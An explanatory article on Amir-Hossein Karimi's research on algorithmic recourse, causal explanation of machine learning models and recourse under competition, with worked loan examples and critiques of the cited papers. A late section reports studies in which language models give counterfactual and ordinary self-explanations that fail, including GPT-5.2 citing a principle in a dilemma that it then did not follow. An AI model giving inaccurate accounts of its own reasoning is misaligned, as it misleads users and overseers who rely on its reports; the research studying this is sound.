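# Amir-Hossein Karimi's research on causal and trustworthy machine learning at the University of Waterloo

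## What has Karimi set out to do at Waterloo?

Amir-Hossein Karimi is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, where he leads the Collaborative Human-AI Reasoning Machines (CHARM) Lab. He studies machine learning systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as whether to grant someone a loan or bail. His work draws on explainable AI, methods that aim to show why a model gave a particular output, and on causal inference, the study of what causes what and what would happen if someone changed something.

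Karimi laid out a research agenda in a faculty seminar at Waterloo in April 2023, about five months before taking up a post there. In the abstract of *Towards Trustworthy Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023), Karimi asked how people can recover from or overturn a bad decision by an AI system, how to assess the safety, factuality and ethics of such systems so that people have grounds for trusting them, and how engineers should design systems that use the best of both human and machine abilities. Karimi repeated this agenda after most of a year in the job, in a second seminar with the same title and a word-for-word identical abstract, *Towards Trustworthy Human-Machine Collaboration* (2024).

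Karimi's answer to all three is more interaction between people and machines. The abstract describes ChatGPT as the latest in a line of interfaces that runs from the keyboard and mouse through touchscreens and voice, each a more natural way to use a computer than the last. Karimi sees more discussion between people and intelligent agents as the next step, and "intelligence augmentation", where machines add to what people can do, as the final goal. (The same goal appears in a statement on existential safety on the Future of Life Institute's page *Amir-Hossein Karimi*.) This answer seems to fit some of the questions better than others. A refused applicant clearly gains from being able to ask the bank's system what to do next. It is less obvious that more conversation helps anyone find out whether a system's statements are true, since a system can give long, fluent answers that are wrong.

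The CHARM Lab's mission on the Vector Institute's page *Amir-Hossein Karimi* repeats the three aims nearly verbatim under the heading of "trustworthy human-AI symbiosis". It also names healthcare and education as areas of application, and causal inference, explainable AI and program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs that meet a given specification) as tools. A later description, in the University of Waterloo's *New O’Donovan Chairs to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025), replaces education with finance and adds neuro-symbolic methods (neural networks combined with explicit rules or logic) and ideas from the social sciences and behavioural economics.

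Karimi joined the University of Waterloo's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering as an assistant professor in machine learning on 1 September 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Amir-Hossein Karimi becomes Assistant Professor at University of Waterloo, Canada* (2023). He became a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, at the same time. He was returning to Waterloo, where he earned a master's degree in 2018 before completing a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2023, according to the university's profile *Amir-Hossein Karimi*.

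Two years later the Faculty of Engineering gave Karimi the O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI, which provides $100,000 a year in research support for five years from 1 September 2025. According to *Waterloo.AI Faculty named Val O’Donovan chair holders in trustworthy and adaptive AI* (2025), the term can be renewed for three more years, and the money supports research programmes, interdisciplinary work and hands-on learning for undergraduates. The chair dates from 2000, and the faculty has now split it in two. Hassan Baaj, the associate dean who announced the change, described Karimi's half as "focused on trust and human-AI collaboration". The other half, on critical real-world decision-making, went to Sirisha Rambhatla, who works on efficient and adaptive models for fields such as aviation and manufacturing.

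Causal inference is prominent in the lab's mission, though none of the three questions mentions causes. *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, a 2023 conference tutorial that Karimi gave with Raha Moraffah, Adrienne Raglin, Huan Liu and others, gives part of the reason. They argued that the usual work on fair, transparent and robust models leaves out how people think, and that people think in terms of causes. They covered causal approaches to interpretability, fairness and robustness for fifty minutes each. A 2026 position paper takes the causal view of explanation further. The claim about human thinking is broad, though, and the case for causal inference is easiest to see in a narrower problem that Karimi worked on as a doctoral student, which corresponds to the first seminar question.

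### From explanation to recourse

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application a bank's model rejects. She would want to know why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in future. The second question is about algorithmic recourse, which means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. According to the survey, she needs both answers because she has to understand her situation to act on it.

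The standard way to answer the "why" question is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a person's features would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the idea for automated decisions in 2017. A program produces the explanation by searching for the profile nearest to the applicant's, on some chosen measure of distance, for which the model would have given the opposite answer. The designer can also require that the profile be plausible, for instance that it resemble people in the data. The search requires access to the model but no knowledge of how one feature affects another.

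*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), presented at the 2021 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, argued that it is a mistake to treat such an explanation as advice, because doing so ignores what happens to a person's other features when one of them changes. An applicant might be told to save $5,000, for example, because the model would have approved a person with $5,000 more in the bank. Some researchers had already ruled out advice that nobody could follow, such as becoming younger, but the paper argued that this did not fix the problem.

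### The loan example

Their main example is an invented bank that adds an applicant's annual salary to five times their savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

Changing either feature alone could make up the missing $25,000. The salary could be $100,000, or the savings could be $30,000, since each dollar saved counts five times. Both are counterfactual explanations, and a bank that gave them as advice would be telling the applicant to get a raise of a third or save another $5,000.

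Now suppose that people in this world save in proportion to what they earn. Karimi and colleagues write this down as a structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. Salary here has no causes within the model. Savings follow the equation

savings = 0.3 × salary + *U*,

where *U* is a personal term for everything else that bears on this applicant's balance, such as thrift or a gift from a relative. An action by the applicant is then an intervention: it sets a variable to a value from outside and lets the effects run through the causal model. If the applicant gets a raise, the salary changes because of the action and the savings change because of the salary.

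To work out how an action would change a particular person's situation, the authors use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First, they infer the unobserved factors from what the bank can see. Thirty per cent of the applicant's $75,000 salary is $22,500, and the applicant has $25,000 in savings, so *U* is $2,500. Second, they make the intervention, here by setting the salary to $85,000. Third, they recompute everything downstream with *U* held fixed, which gives savings of 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000. The bank's total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000, which is exactly $225,000, and the loan goes through.

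Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and $1.50 through savings (five times thirty cents), so closing a $25,000 gap takes a $10,000 raise.

| Situation | Salary | Savings | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application as it stands | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Higher salary, savings unchanged | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Higher savings, salary unchanged | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
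| Raise to $85,000, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise to $100,000, savings follow | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |

An applicant who took the first explanation as advice and held out for $100,000 would end up in the last row, $37,500 over the threshold, after asking an employer for two and a half times the raise needed. The applicant would match the exact profile in the explanation only by getting the raise and saving none of it.

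The comparison with the savings route is less clear-cut. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing the change in each feature the person acts on by that feature's range, which makes salary and savings comparable. On this scale, the extra $5,000 in savings takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. The order reverses in plain dollars, so this part of the result depends on the choice of scale, whereas a $10,000 raise takes less effort than a $25,000 one on any sensible scale. The model also doesn't account for time. At a savings rate of 30 per cent, a person with a $10,000 raise needs about a year to save the additional $3,000.

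### When the advice fails outright

In the loan example, bad advice wastes effort but still gets the applicant a loan. In the paper's other example, farmers use a model that predicts yield to choose where to plant rice, and bad advice may achieve nothing. If an explanation points to a higher field, farmers who move there will also be planting somewhere colder, because temperature falls by roughly 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Temperature affects rice too, so the predicted yield may not change.

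Karimi and colleagues prove that if a person acts only on the features that a counterfactual explanation changes, the result will in general match the profile in the explanation only when those features have no effect on any others. In the loan example, this condition holds for savings but not for salary. A designer could limit the advice to features that meet the condition, but that would rule out suggesting a better-paid job.

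They propose searching over actions instead of profiles. Their method looks for the set of interventions that would reverse the decision with the least effort, after accounting for the interventions' effects in the causal model. They also prove that the action it finds never takes more effort than one read off a counterfactual explanation, provided both are open to the person. This follows directly from choosing the action that takes the least effort, so the interesting question is how much effort the method saves in practice.

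They tested this on a public dataset of German credit applicants, using gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. The model classed as risky a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual explanation was a man of 38, so following it would mean waiting six years. The search over interventions found a plan that took 42 per cent less effort by the paper's measure: waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which in the causal model also shortens the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, actions based on counterfactual explanations took on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal ones when the bank's model was a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a probability), and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

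These are differences between two calculations, not between two groups of borrowers. The causal equations came from linear regressions fitted to the same kind of data, and both the benefit and the effort were calculated from that fitted model. So the experiment shows that ignoring causal links can add a lot of effort if the links are roughly as modelled. It didn't test whether real applicants would find a year's wait and a smaller loan easier than the six-year option, although that seems very likely.

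The causal model also allows finer distinctions about what a person can do. Nobody can act on their race, and no action should be able to change it indirectly. An applicant cannot set their credit score directly, but it moves when salary or savings move, so the right advice is to act on those. Interventions also differ in whether they preserve existing causal links. Someone who borrows from family to raise a bank balance will presumably keep saving out of each pay cheque, so the loan adds to the balance without cutting its link to salary. A farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse cuts the link between altitude and temperature. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide which kind of action is realistic before the search begins.

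Karimi and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". In the loan example, the target was correct both times, and the model would have approved someone with $100,000 and $25,000. The explanation lacked the equation for savings, which describes how people save and so could not be learned from the bank's rule. According to the survey, explaining a decision requires knowing how the model's inputs relate to its output, while recommending an action also requires knowing how the inputs cause one another. That may be why the vast majority of the more than fifty methods it covers produce only explanations. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera acknowledge that the true causal model "is rarely known". Their invented bank also has only one applicant, so nobody else is competing for the loan.

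## Why does Karimi treat explanation as a causal problem?

Karimi's earlier work on recourse used causal models to give better advice. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) makes the much broader argument that the questions people ask of explainable AI are causal questions "in disguise", and that a correct explanation is whatever the true causal model of the system implies. The paper contains two theorems but no experiments.

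The argument starts from how little researchers in the field agree on. They have written so many surveys of explanation methods that there is a survey of the surveys. They dispute what "explainable" means, and whether to build models simple enough to read or to explain complex ones afterwards. Their metrics conflict, and they worry that explanations are unfair, change with tiny changes to the input, or leave room for manipulation. Several popular methods have failed basic sanity checks. In 2018, for example, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanations looked much the same whether or not the network had been trained.

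Many researchers blame the lack of a ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation to compare others against. Some have instead proposed axioms that explanations should satisfy, but Karimi points out that methods with appealing axioms have also failed sanity checks. He thinks the ground truth exists but is very hard to obtain.

### An earlier test of saliency maps

One of the failed checks that Karimi cites comes from his own 2022 paper, *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, which examines how closely an explanation of a prediction is related to the prediction itself. He worked on it mainly as an intern at Google Research, with Krikamol Muandet, Simon Kornblith, Bernhard Schölkopf and Been Kim, and they presented it at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

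Karimi and his coauthors studied saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution that uses a heatmap to score how much each part of an image contributed to the output. They intervened on the settings an engineer chooses before training a network, such as the learning rate and the rule for updating the weights. If the random seed stays the same, these settings completely determine the finished network, and so its prediction and heatmap for any image. If the heatmap explains the prediction, a setting that changes one a lot should change the other a lot.

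Training thousands of networks would have taken too much computation, so Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection with 30,000 small networks for each of four image datasets. Its makers had chosen the settings at random, which makes comparing the networks close to a randomised experiment. For each image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much changing a setting affected the predictions and the heatmaps from four common explanation methods, averaging over the other settings. They then correlated the effects on the predictions with the effects on the heatmaps. Their benchmark was a dummy explanation that repeats the prediction, which gives a correlation of exactly 1.

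For the real methods, it reached about 0.5 at most. They also shuffled the predictions and recomputed the heatmaps to try to separate the influence that settings have on a heatmap through the prediction from the influence that bypasses it. The gap between the real methods and the dummy was widest for the most accurate networks, the ones people are most likely to use. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction, even though Grad-CAM had arguably passed the 2018 sanity check.

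The dummy is a questionable ideal, though. Two networks can both label a photo "horse", one because of the animal's shape and the other because of the grass, and good heatmaps should differ even though the predictions are the same. Accurate networks mostly agree in their predictions, so some of the widening gap could come from heatmaps correctly showing differences in how the networks reach them. The networks studied were also tiny, with under 5,000 parameters, and the best of them correctly classified only 57 per cent of the photos in one standard dataset.

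### From explanation questions to causal queries

Karimi sorts explanation questions into three groups and matches each to a rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions by how much causal knowledge they require.

| Subject | Questions | Causal query |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains its distribution? What factors produced it? | Observational: what goes with what |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal parts work? | Interventional: what happens if someone sets a variable |
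| A decision | Why this output? Why would a different input have changed it? | Counterfactual: what would have happened in this case |

Existing methods fit into the same groups. Clustering describes data, feature attribution describes a model, and counterfactual explanations concern single decisions. The match is loosest for data, because observational queries only concern correlations, which aren't enough to explain what produced the data.

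Karimi then defines an "accurate and complete" answer as one that exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. His first theorem is that anyone who has this model can answer all six questions, given standard assumptions such as no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. This follows from what such a model contains. His second theorem is that anyone with a different model will get at least one of the six wrong. To prove it, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one question, which is very nearly the theorem itself, given his definition.

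The assumption can also fail. In the loan example, savings were 0.3 × salary + *U*. Someone could define *V* as half of *U* and write savings = 0.3 × salary + 2*V*. This changes the equation and the distribution of the unobserved term, but it doesn't change any prediction about salary and savings, including the counterfactual ones. So to explain something, people only need a model that gives the same answer as the true one to the question they are asking, and most people ask one question rather than six.

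Karimi expects to be accused of tautology, and he compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a problem. Researchers almost never have it, but it defines the limit they try to approach. This seems a fair defence of the theorems as definitions. They make precise what Karimi means by a correct explanation, but give little independent reason to accept that meaning.

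Some researchers already regarded access to a causal model as an explanation in itself, as Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) found in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*. Karimi adds the claim that complete answers require the true causal model.

### The trained model and the world

A causal model can describe either the trained model or the part of the world it makes predictions about, and the two descriptions can lead to opposite explanations.

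Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict strokes from records that list patients' medicines but not their blood pressure. Doctors prescribe blood pressure pills to people who are already at high risk, so the network learns to give anyone on the pills a higher score. A patient asks why her score is high. "Because you take these pills" is a correct causal explanation of the network's output, since deleting the pills from her record would lower the score. But her actual risk comes from her high blood pressure, and the pills reduce that risk. If she took the explanation as medical advice and stopped taking them, her chance of a stroke would rise even though her score fell.

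Karimi assigns a question like why most successful applicants are male to the causal model of the world, and questions about a network's internal parts to the causal model of the network. But in his first theorem he uses a single model of "the data-generating process" to answer both kinds of question. This works only if that model includes both the world and the network, because a complete account of what causes strokes would not show what a particular network does with a list of medicines.

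The distinction also matters for his criticism of LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME varies the inputs around a case at random, records the outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Karimi objects that it varies each input independently and so tests the model on combinations that don't occur in reality, for which its behaviour is arbitrary. That is a defect for a doctor who wants to understand strokes, but an engineer who wants to know what the network does with a mistyped record might want to test those combinations.

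The obstacles are different too. Engineers already have every equation in a trained network, and Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of networks' internals) a successful example of exact causal discovery. But nobody can follow billions of tiny steps, so researchers have to group them into a few variables that mean something to people. In medicine or lending, variables such as blood pressure and income already mean something, but researchers often don't know which affect which.

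Karimi's two main requests correspond to these obstacles. "Concept discovery" means finding variables that people understand, including ones nobody thought to look for, and "relation discovery" means finding the causal links between them. He also wants systems that let users correct an approximate causal model as they go, which fits his earlier calls for more interaction between people and machines.

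### Objections

Karimi discusses the alternative view that people don't reason in structural causal models. On this view, people understand a collision between balls in terms of objects, forces and friction, and they ask what would have happened if one ball had not been there, which is awkward to express as a change to a variable. He replies that researchers could add more abstract layers on top of the equations, but he grants that this is unsolved and that critics may want quite different tools.

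This objection weakens the 2023 tutorial by Moraffah and colleagues more than the 2026 argument, because the tutorial relied on the claim that people think in terms of causes. The 2026 argument depends less on psychology, since an explanation can be correct even if people find it hard to follow.

Another alternative is the potential outcomes framework, which many statisticians prefer to Pearl's. It describes an effect as the difference between what happens to someone with and without a treatment. Karimi says explanation questions are causal in either framework. He considers potential outcomes better suited to averages (does eight hours of sleep improve people's mood more than four?) than to individuals (would I be in a better mood today if I had slept eight hours?). This contrast seems overstated, because potential outcomes are also defined for individuals. Karimi and colleagues used them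 that way in the saliency study, treating each image as an individual.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) pose a harder problem for the idea of a single answer key. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, they argue that a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. The patient in the hospital example may need to hear why doctors prescribe the pills, but her cardiologist already knows. A causal model can therefore determine which explanations are true and still leave open which of them to give. Karimi accepts part of this argument. He wants explanations at a level of detail that suits the audience, and he writes that no single set of variables is correct for everyone.

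### What if nobody can identify the causal model?

Karimi concedes that researchers will rarely have the true causal model. Different causal models can produce the same data. If people who sleep more are in better moods, sleep may improve mood, good moods may improve sleep, or something else may affect both, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily show which. Even when the data are enough to identify the right model, the number of possible models quickly becomes too large to search as the number of variables grows.

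A correct answer can still exist even if nobody can find it out. But this difficulty weakens the promise that a correct answer will give researchers a way to measure progress, because the comparison with the Bayes optimal classifier no longer holds. Researchers can rank two classifiers by their errors on new cases without knowing the best possible one. To test a counterfactual explanation of a patient's stroke in the same way, they would need to see what would have happened to that patient on different treatment, and nobody ever sees both outcomes. A randomised trial can measure average effects, when it is affordable and ethical.

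This problem mostly goes away for a trained network, because an engineer can compare the network's outputs on the original and altered records. Karimi's case is therefore stronger for explaining the network than for explaining the world, where a wrong explanation can lead someone to stop taking their pills.

Karimi settles for approximate causal models of the world. He argues that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes, so explanations based on mechanisms should hold up better than ones based on correlations. This is plausible if the approximation is good, but a model with one causal arrow reversed could lead to harmful recommendations. Karimi lists the effect of such errors on explanations among his open research questions. He also accepts that correlations may be enough for people who only want to spot patterns, biases or anomalies.

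### Attribution without a causal model

That exception covers some of his own work. *Prospector Heads* (Machiraju, Derry and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding the parts of an input that are typical of a class, such as the tumour in a microscope slide. Karimi was one of nine authors, most of them at Stanford. The tool takes an existing network's internal representations of small patches of the slide and clusters them into a few "concepts". Using labels for whole slides only, it then learns which concepts, and which pairs of nearby concepts, are more common in slides with cancer. It scores each patch by the concepts around it.

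Machiraju and colleagues compared the method with others on a 100-point measure of how well each picks out the right regions. It beat the best alternative by 8.5 points at finding sentences about genetics in articles on diseases, by 26.3 points at finding tumours, and by 22.0 points at finding the places where proteins bind zinc.

They warn that the tool is not meant to explain a model's reasoning. Its weights reflect correlations between concepts and labels, so if every cancer slide had come from a hospital that used a different stain, the stain might score highly. In Karimi's later scheme, the tool gives an observational answer to a question about data. Its clustering step is a simple kind of concept discovery, but the tool does no relation discovery. When a task is narrow enough, researchers can have a usable answer key without a causal model, as they did here because experts had already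 marked where the tumours were.

### Do counterfactual explanations work for language models?

A user can ask a language model what change to an input would have changed its answer. Researchers can check the reply by giving the edited input to the same model in a fresh session.

The replies often fail this check. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. The models did well on some datasets, such as film reviews, but in the basic set-up none produced the intended answer more than 13 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems. One model was asked to rewrite a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

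Even a reply that passes may explain little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used datasets small enough to run a model on every possible input, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the ones models gave for income predictions worked 97 per cent of the time on average, but the changes were usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change instead, the success rate on income fell to 36 per cent, mostly because the models changed too little.

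Larger models may be better at this. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, a model's edit changed its own answer about 12 percentage points more often. They did not compare the edits with the smallest ones that would have worked, so this doesn't contradict the 2025 result. When a model was asked to name its reasons first, its edits looked more sensible to people but changed its answer less often. All three studies used models that are now well behind the best.

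Another option is to experiment on the prompt instead of relying on the model's own account. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) mask parts of a prompt, generate many outputs, since the same prompt can produce a different text each time, and score them with a second program. In their simplest example, a model wrote 100 stories from a prompt asking for "a horrible short story about a dog". Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment went from negative to positive, although many of the stories were still gloomy. This is a causal explanation of the trained model in Karimi's sense, and it didn't require discovering a causal graph.

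Testing a language model on masked or artificial text is open to much the same objection that Karimi makes to LIME. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such text can make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't, for instance by refusing to answer. They add that a model may give the same answer without the relevant words because it relies on what it learned in training, and that even a missing comma can change an answer.

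In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided artificial edits by pairing similar cases from real datasets. They tested ordinary explanations rather than counterfactual ones, and asked whether reading a model's explanation of one case helps an observer model predict its answer to a similar case. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' errors. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

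In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped people as well as AI judges predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. The gain depended heavily on how Hong and Roth wrote the questions, and it was about twice as large for a weak AI judge as for a strong one.

Still, Mayne and colleagues found that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

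## When does advice to rejected applicants stop working?

The bank in the loan example would lend to anyone who met its rule, but real banks have limited money. If a bank has ten loans left and a hundred people follow its advice on how to qualify, ninety of them will have made the effort for nothing.

Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) modelled this kind of competition in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, which they first posted in August 2025 as *From Individual to Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*. In their model, rejected people (seekers) can turn to several decision makers (providers), such as banks, each with its own rule and a limited number of places. Earlier models of competing seekers had only one provider.

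### Sharing out the places

A program first works out the recourse cost for every pair of seeker and provider, a number for how hard the cheapest successful action would be. Khotanlou and colleagues convert each cost into a weight:

w = exp(−γ × cost)

An action that costs nothing has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the cost rises, at a rate set by the positive number γ. The weight represents how well off the seeker is with that provider, and a seeker with no provider gets 0.

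A central planner then assigns each seeker to at most one provider, within each provider's capacity, to maximize the total weight. The welfare gap is the difference between this total and the ideal total, where every seeker gets the provider that requires the least effort from them.

Suppose there are three seekers and two banks, and γ is 1.

| Seeker | Cost at bank 1 | Cost at bank 2 | Weight at bank 1 | Weight at bank 2 |
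|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.607 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.819 | 0.368 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.741 | 0.670 |

All three would find bank 1 easier, so the ideal total is 2.464 (using unrounded weights). But suppose bank 1 has one place and bank 2 has two. The planner gives bank 1's place to B, which makes the total 2.096 and the welfare gap about 0.37. A has the lowest cost at bank 1, but B would lose the most by going to bank 2, where B's weight would be 0.45 lower, compared with 0.30 for A and 0.07 for C.

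Moving one place from bank 2 to bank 1 lets A in as well and raises the total to 2.394. Moving the other place too would give everyone their first choice and close the gap. In general, if there are as many places as seekers, the planner can close the gap by giving each provider as many places as there are seekers who prefer it. If there are fewer places, the planner serves the seekers with the highest weights at their preferred providers. The seekers left out are those who would have found it hardest to qualify anywhere.

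Moving capacity usually costs something, so another version of the model subtracts a penalty β for each place that a provider gains or loses. Moving one place changes the capacity of two banks, so it incurs a penalty of 2β. In the example, the first move adds 0.298 to the total, so it is worthwhile if β is below 0.149. The second adds only 0.070, so it is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.035. With β at 0.1, the planner would make only the first move.

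### How much does reallocation help?

Khotanlou and colleagues tested the model on three datasets. Two-Moon is a small synthetic benchmark, Credit contains records of credit card clients, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants. The providers were classifiers of four common types, and the seekers were people every provider had rejected. There were as many places as seekers, initially spread at random across the providers. The table shows the share of ideal welfare that the planner reached.

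| | Two-Moon | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Providers | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Initial capacities | 0.931 | 0.841 | 0.832 |
| Reallocation with a penalty | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| Free reallocation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Two-Moon, the planner moved two of the eight places and closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Reallocation with a penalty closed about two-thirds of the gap on Credit and about three-fifths on COMPAS.

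The planner can always give everyone their first choice when it has as many places as seekers and can move the places freely, so the scores of 1.000 aren't really experimental results. (The paper gives the best capacities for Two-Moon as 0, 2, 4 and 4. These add up to 10 instead of 8, which must be an error, but it doesn't affect the score.) Reallocation with a penalty is also guaranteed to do at least as well as no reallocation. The informative results are the size of the initial gap and how much of it a few moves can close.

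Both depend on γ. When γ is 0, every weight is 1 and there is no gap. On Credit, the share of ideal welfare under the initial capacities falls until γ reaches around 1,000, then recovers. Khotanlou and colleagues chose 100 for the two larger datasets, from a range where they found their qualitative results held. At that value, a seeker who needs an action costing 0.01 counts about 55 times as much as one who needs an action costing 0.05, so the scores mostly reflect people who were already close to approval.

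The set-up is also easier on applicants than most real competition, in that nobody has to go without a place. It is artificial in other ways. Khotanlou and colleagues made some providers stricter to find enough people whom all 15 rejected, and one provider seems to have approved nobody in the test data. The COMPAS test is hard to interpret literally, because defendants can't choose among 15 judges who each have a fixed number of favourable decisions to give.

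### Would people follow the plan?

Khotanlou and colleagues attribute the initial losses to seekers applying independently. But the scores of 0.931, 0.841 and 0.832 are calculated as if a planner had already found the best matching for the initial capacities. Without a planner, all three seekers in the example would probably prepare for bank 1, and two would be rejected. If those two got nothing, the total would be at most 0.905, far below the 2.096 achieved with a planner. The experiments may therefore understate how much people lose when nobody coordinates them.

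It's unclear who could act as the planner. A bank is unlikely to give up lending capacity so that a competitor can serve its customers, and the model assumes that providers have no preferences about the matching. Khotanlou and colleagues suggest strategic providers as a topic for future work. Seekers may not cooperate either. The planner sends A to bank 2 at a cost of 0.5, but A could qualify at bank 1 for 0.1 and might get there before B. The model seems better suited to a single organisation with several branches or programmes, which could assign people and move places itself.

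Competition can also change what people have to do to qualify. Jabbari (2026) considers applicants who compete on a score for limited places in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*. If many of them raise their scores, the cut-off rises too, and someone who reaches the old target may still miss out. Jabbari's method chooses both whom to advise and what target score to give them. In experiments, individual targets could make the advice succeed more often, but required more effort from applicants. A common target generally offered a better trade-off when a low or medium success rate was enough.

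### What do the costs measure?

The quality of the matching depends on how accurate the costs are. Khotanlou and colleagues calculated the costs with MACE and DiCE, two programs that search for counterfactual explanations by changing features independently. This can overstate the raise someone needs, as in the loan example.

Ignoring causal effects can also understate the change an applicant needs to make. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5. But if people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs a raise of 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

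Errors like these could match seekers with the wrong providers, since providers weigh features differently. In principle, the fix is simple, because the matching method accepts costs from any source, including a causal model. Khotanlou and colleagues did not test it with causal costs, so their experiments don't show how much causal effects would change the matching.

The distance between two profiles is also a poor measure of how hard a change is for a particular person. One applicant may be able to work more hours while another has to care for a relative. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking people which features they can change and how difficult each change would be. They found that ruling out the features a person can't change made it substantially less likely that a method would find advice that worked. It could also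 reveal differences in difficulty between social groups that a uniform formula had hidden. In the matching model, someone with no feasible action at any bank would have a weight of 0 everywhere, so moving places around would not help them.

### Fairness to the worst off

Maximising total weight favours people who are easy to help. Khotanlou and colleagues therefore tried an alternative that raises each seeker's weight to a power α between 0 and 1 before adding up the results. A lower α makes gains for people with low weights count for more.

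They tested this on COMPAS with γ at 50. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, total welfare fell by 3.4 per cent, from about 5.95 to 5.75, while the lowest weight of any matched seeker doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12. The gain is less impressive in terms of effort, because at this γ a doubled weight means that the worst-off matched seeker's effort fell by only a quarter, from about 0.056 to 0.042.

The measure also leaves out anyone without a match, so a planner could improve the score by dropping the worst-off person. It isn't clear how many people the test covered, but it can't have matched 200. If each had a weight of at least 0.12, the total would be at least 24, but the reported total is only 5.75. So the test either used a much smaller group or left most people without a provider.

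According to the paper, as α nears 0 the method approaches the philosopher John Rawls's "max-min" principle, which puts the worst-off person first. That claim is wrong, because when everyone has a match, the objective approaches a sum of the logarithms of the weights. The logarithm of each weight is −γ × cost, so maximising the sum minimises the total cost.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose one assignment gives two seekers costs of 0.1 and 1.0, and another gives both a cost of 0.6. Max-min selects the second, because its highest cost is 0.6 rather than 1.0. Minimising the total selects the first, because its costs add up to 1.1 rather than 1.2.

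Changing α has the same effect as changing γ, since raising exp(−γ × cost) to the power α gives exp(−αγ × cost). Setting α to 0.01 when γ is 50 produces the same matching as setting γ to 0.5. Much of the unfairness that α corrects therefore comes from choosing a large γ. A planner who wanted to protect the worst off could instead minimise or cap the highest cost.

### What if the causal model is wrong?

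Even an applicant with no competitors can get bad advice if the causal model behind the advice is wrong. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that nobody can guarantee recourse in general without the true structural equations, however much data they have. The exception is an action that affects no other features.

An example adapted from Plečko and colleagues shows why. A person's test score is a personal term, equally likely to be positive or negative, plus 1 point if they take a course. In one world, the course doesn't change the personal term. In another, it reverses the term's sign. Someone who scores 0.5 without the course and needs 1 to pass would get 1.5 with it in the first world and 0.5 in the second. But the distribution of scores across the population is the same in both worlds, with or without the course,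 so even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish the two worlds.

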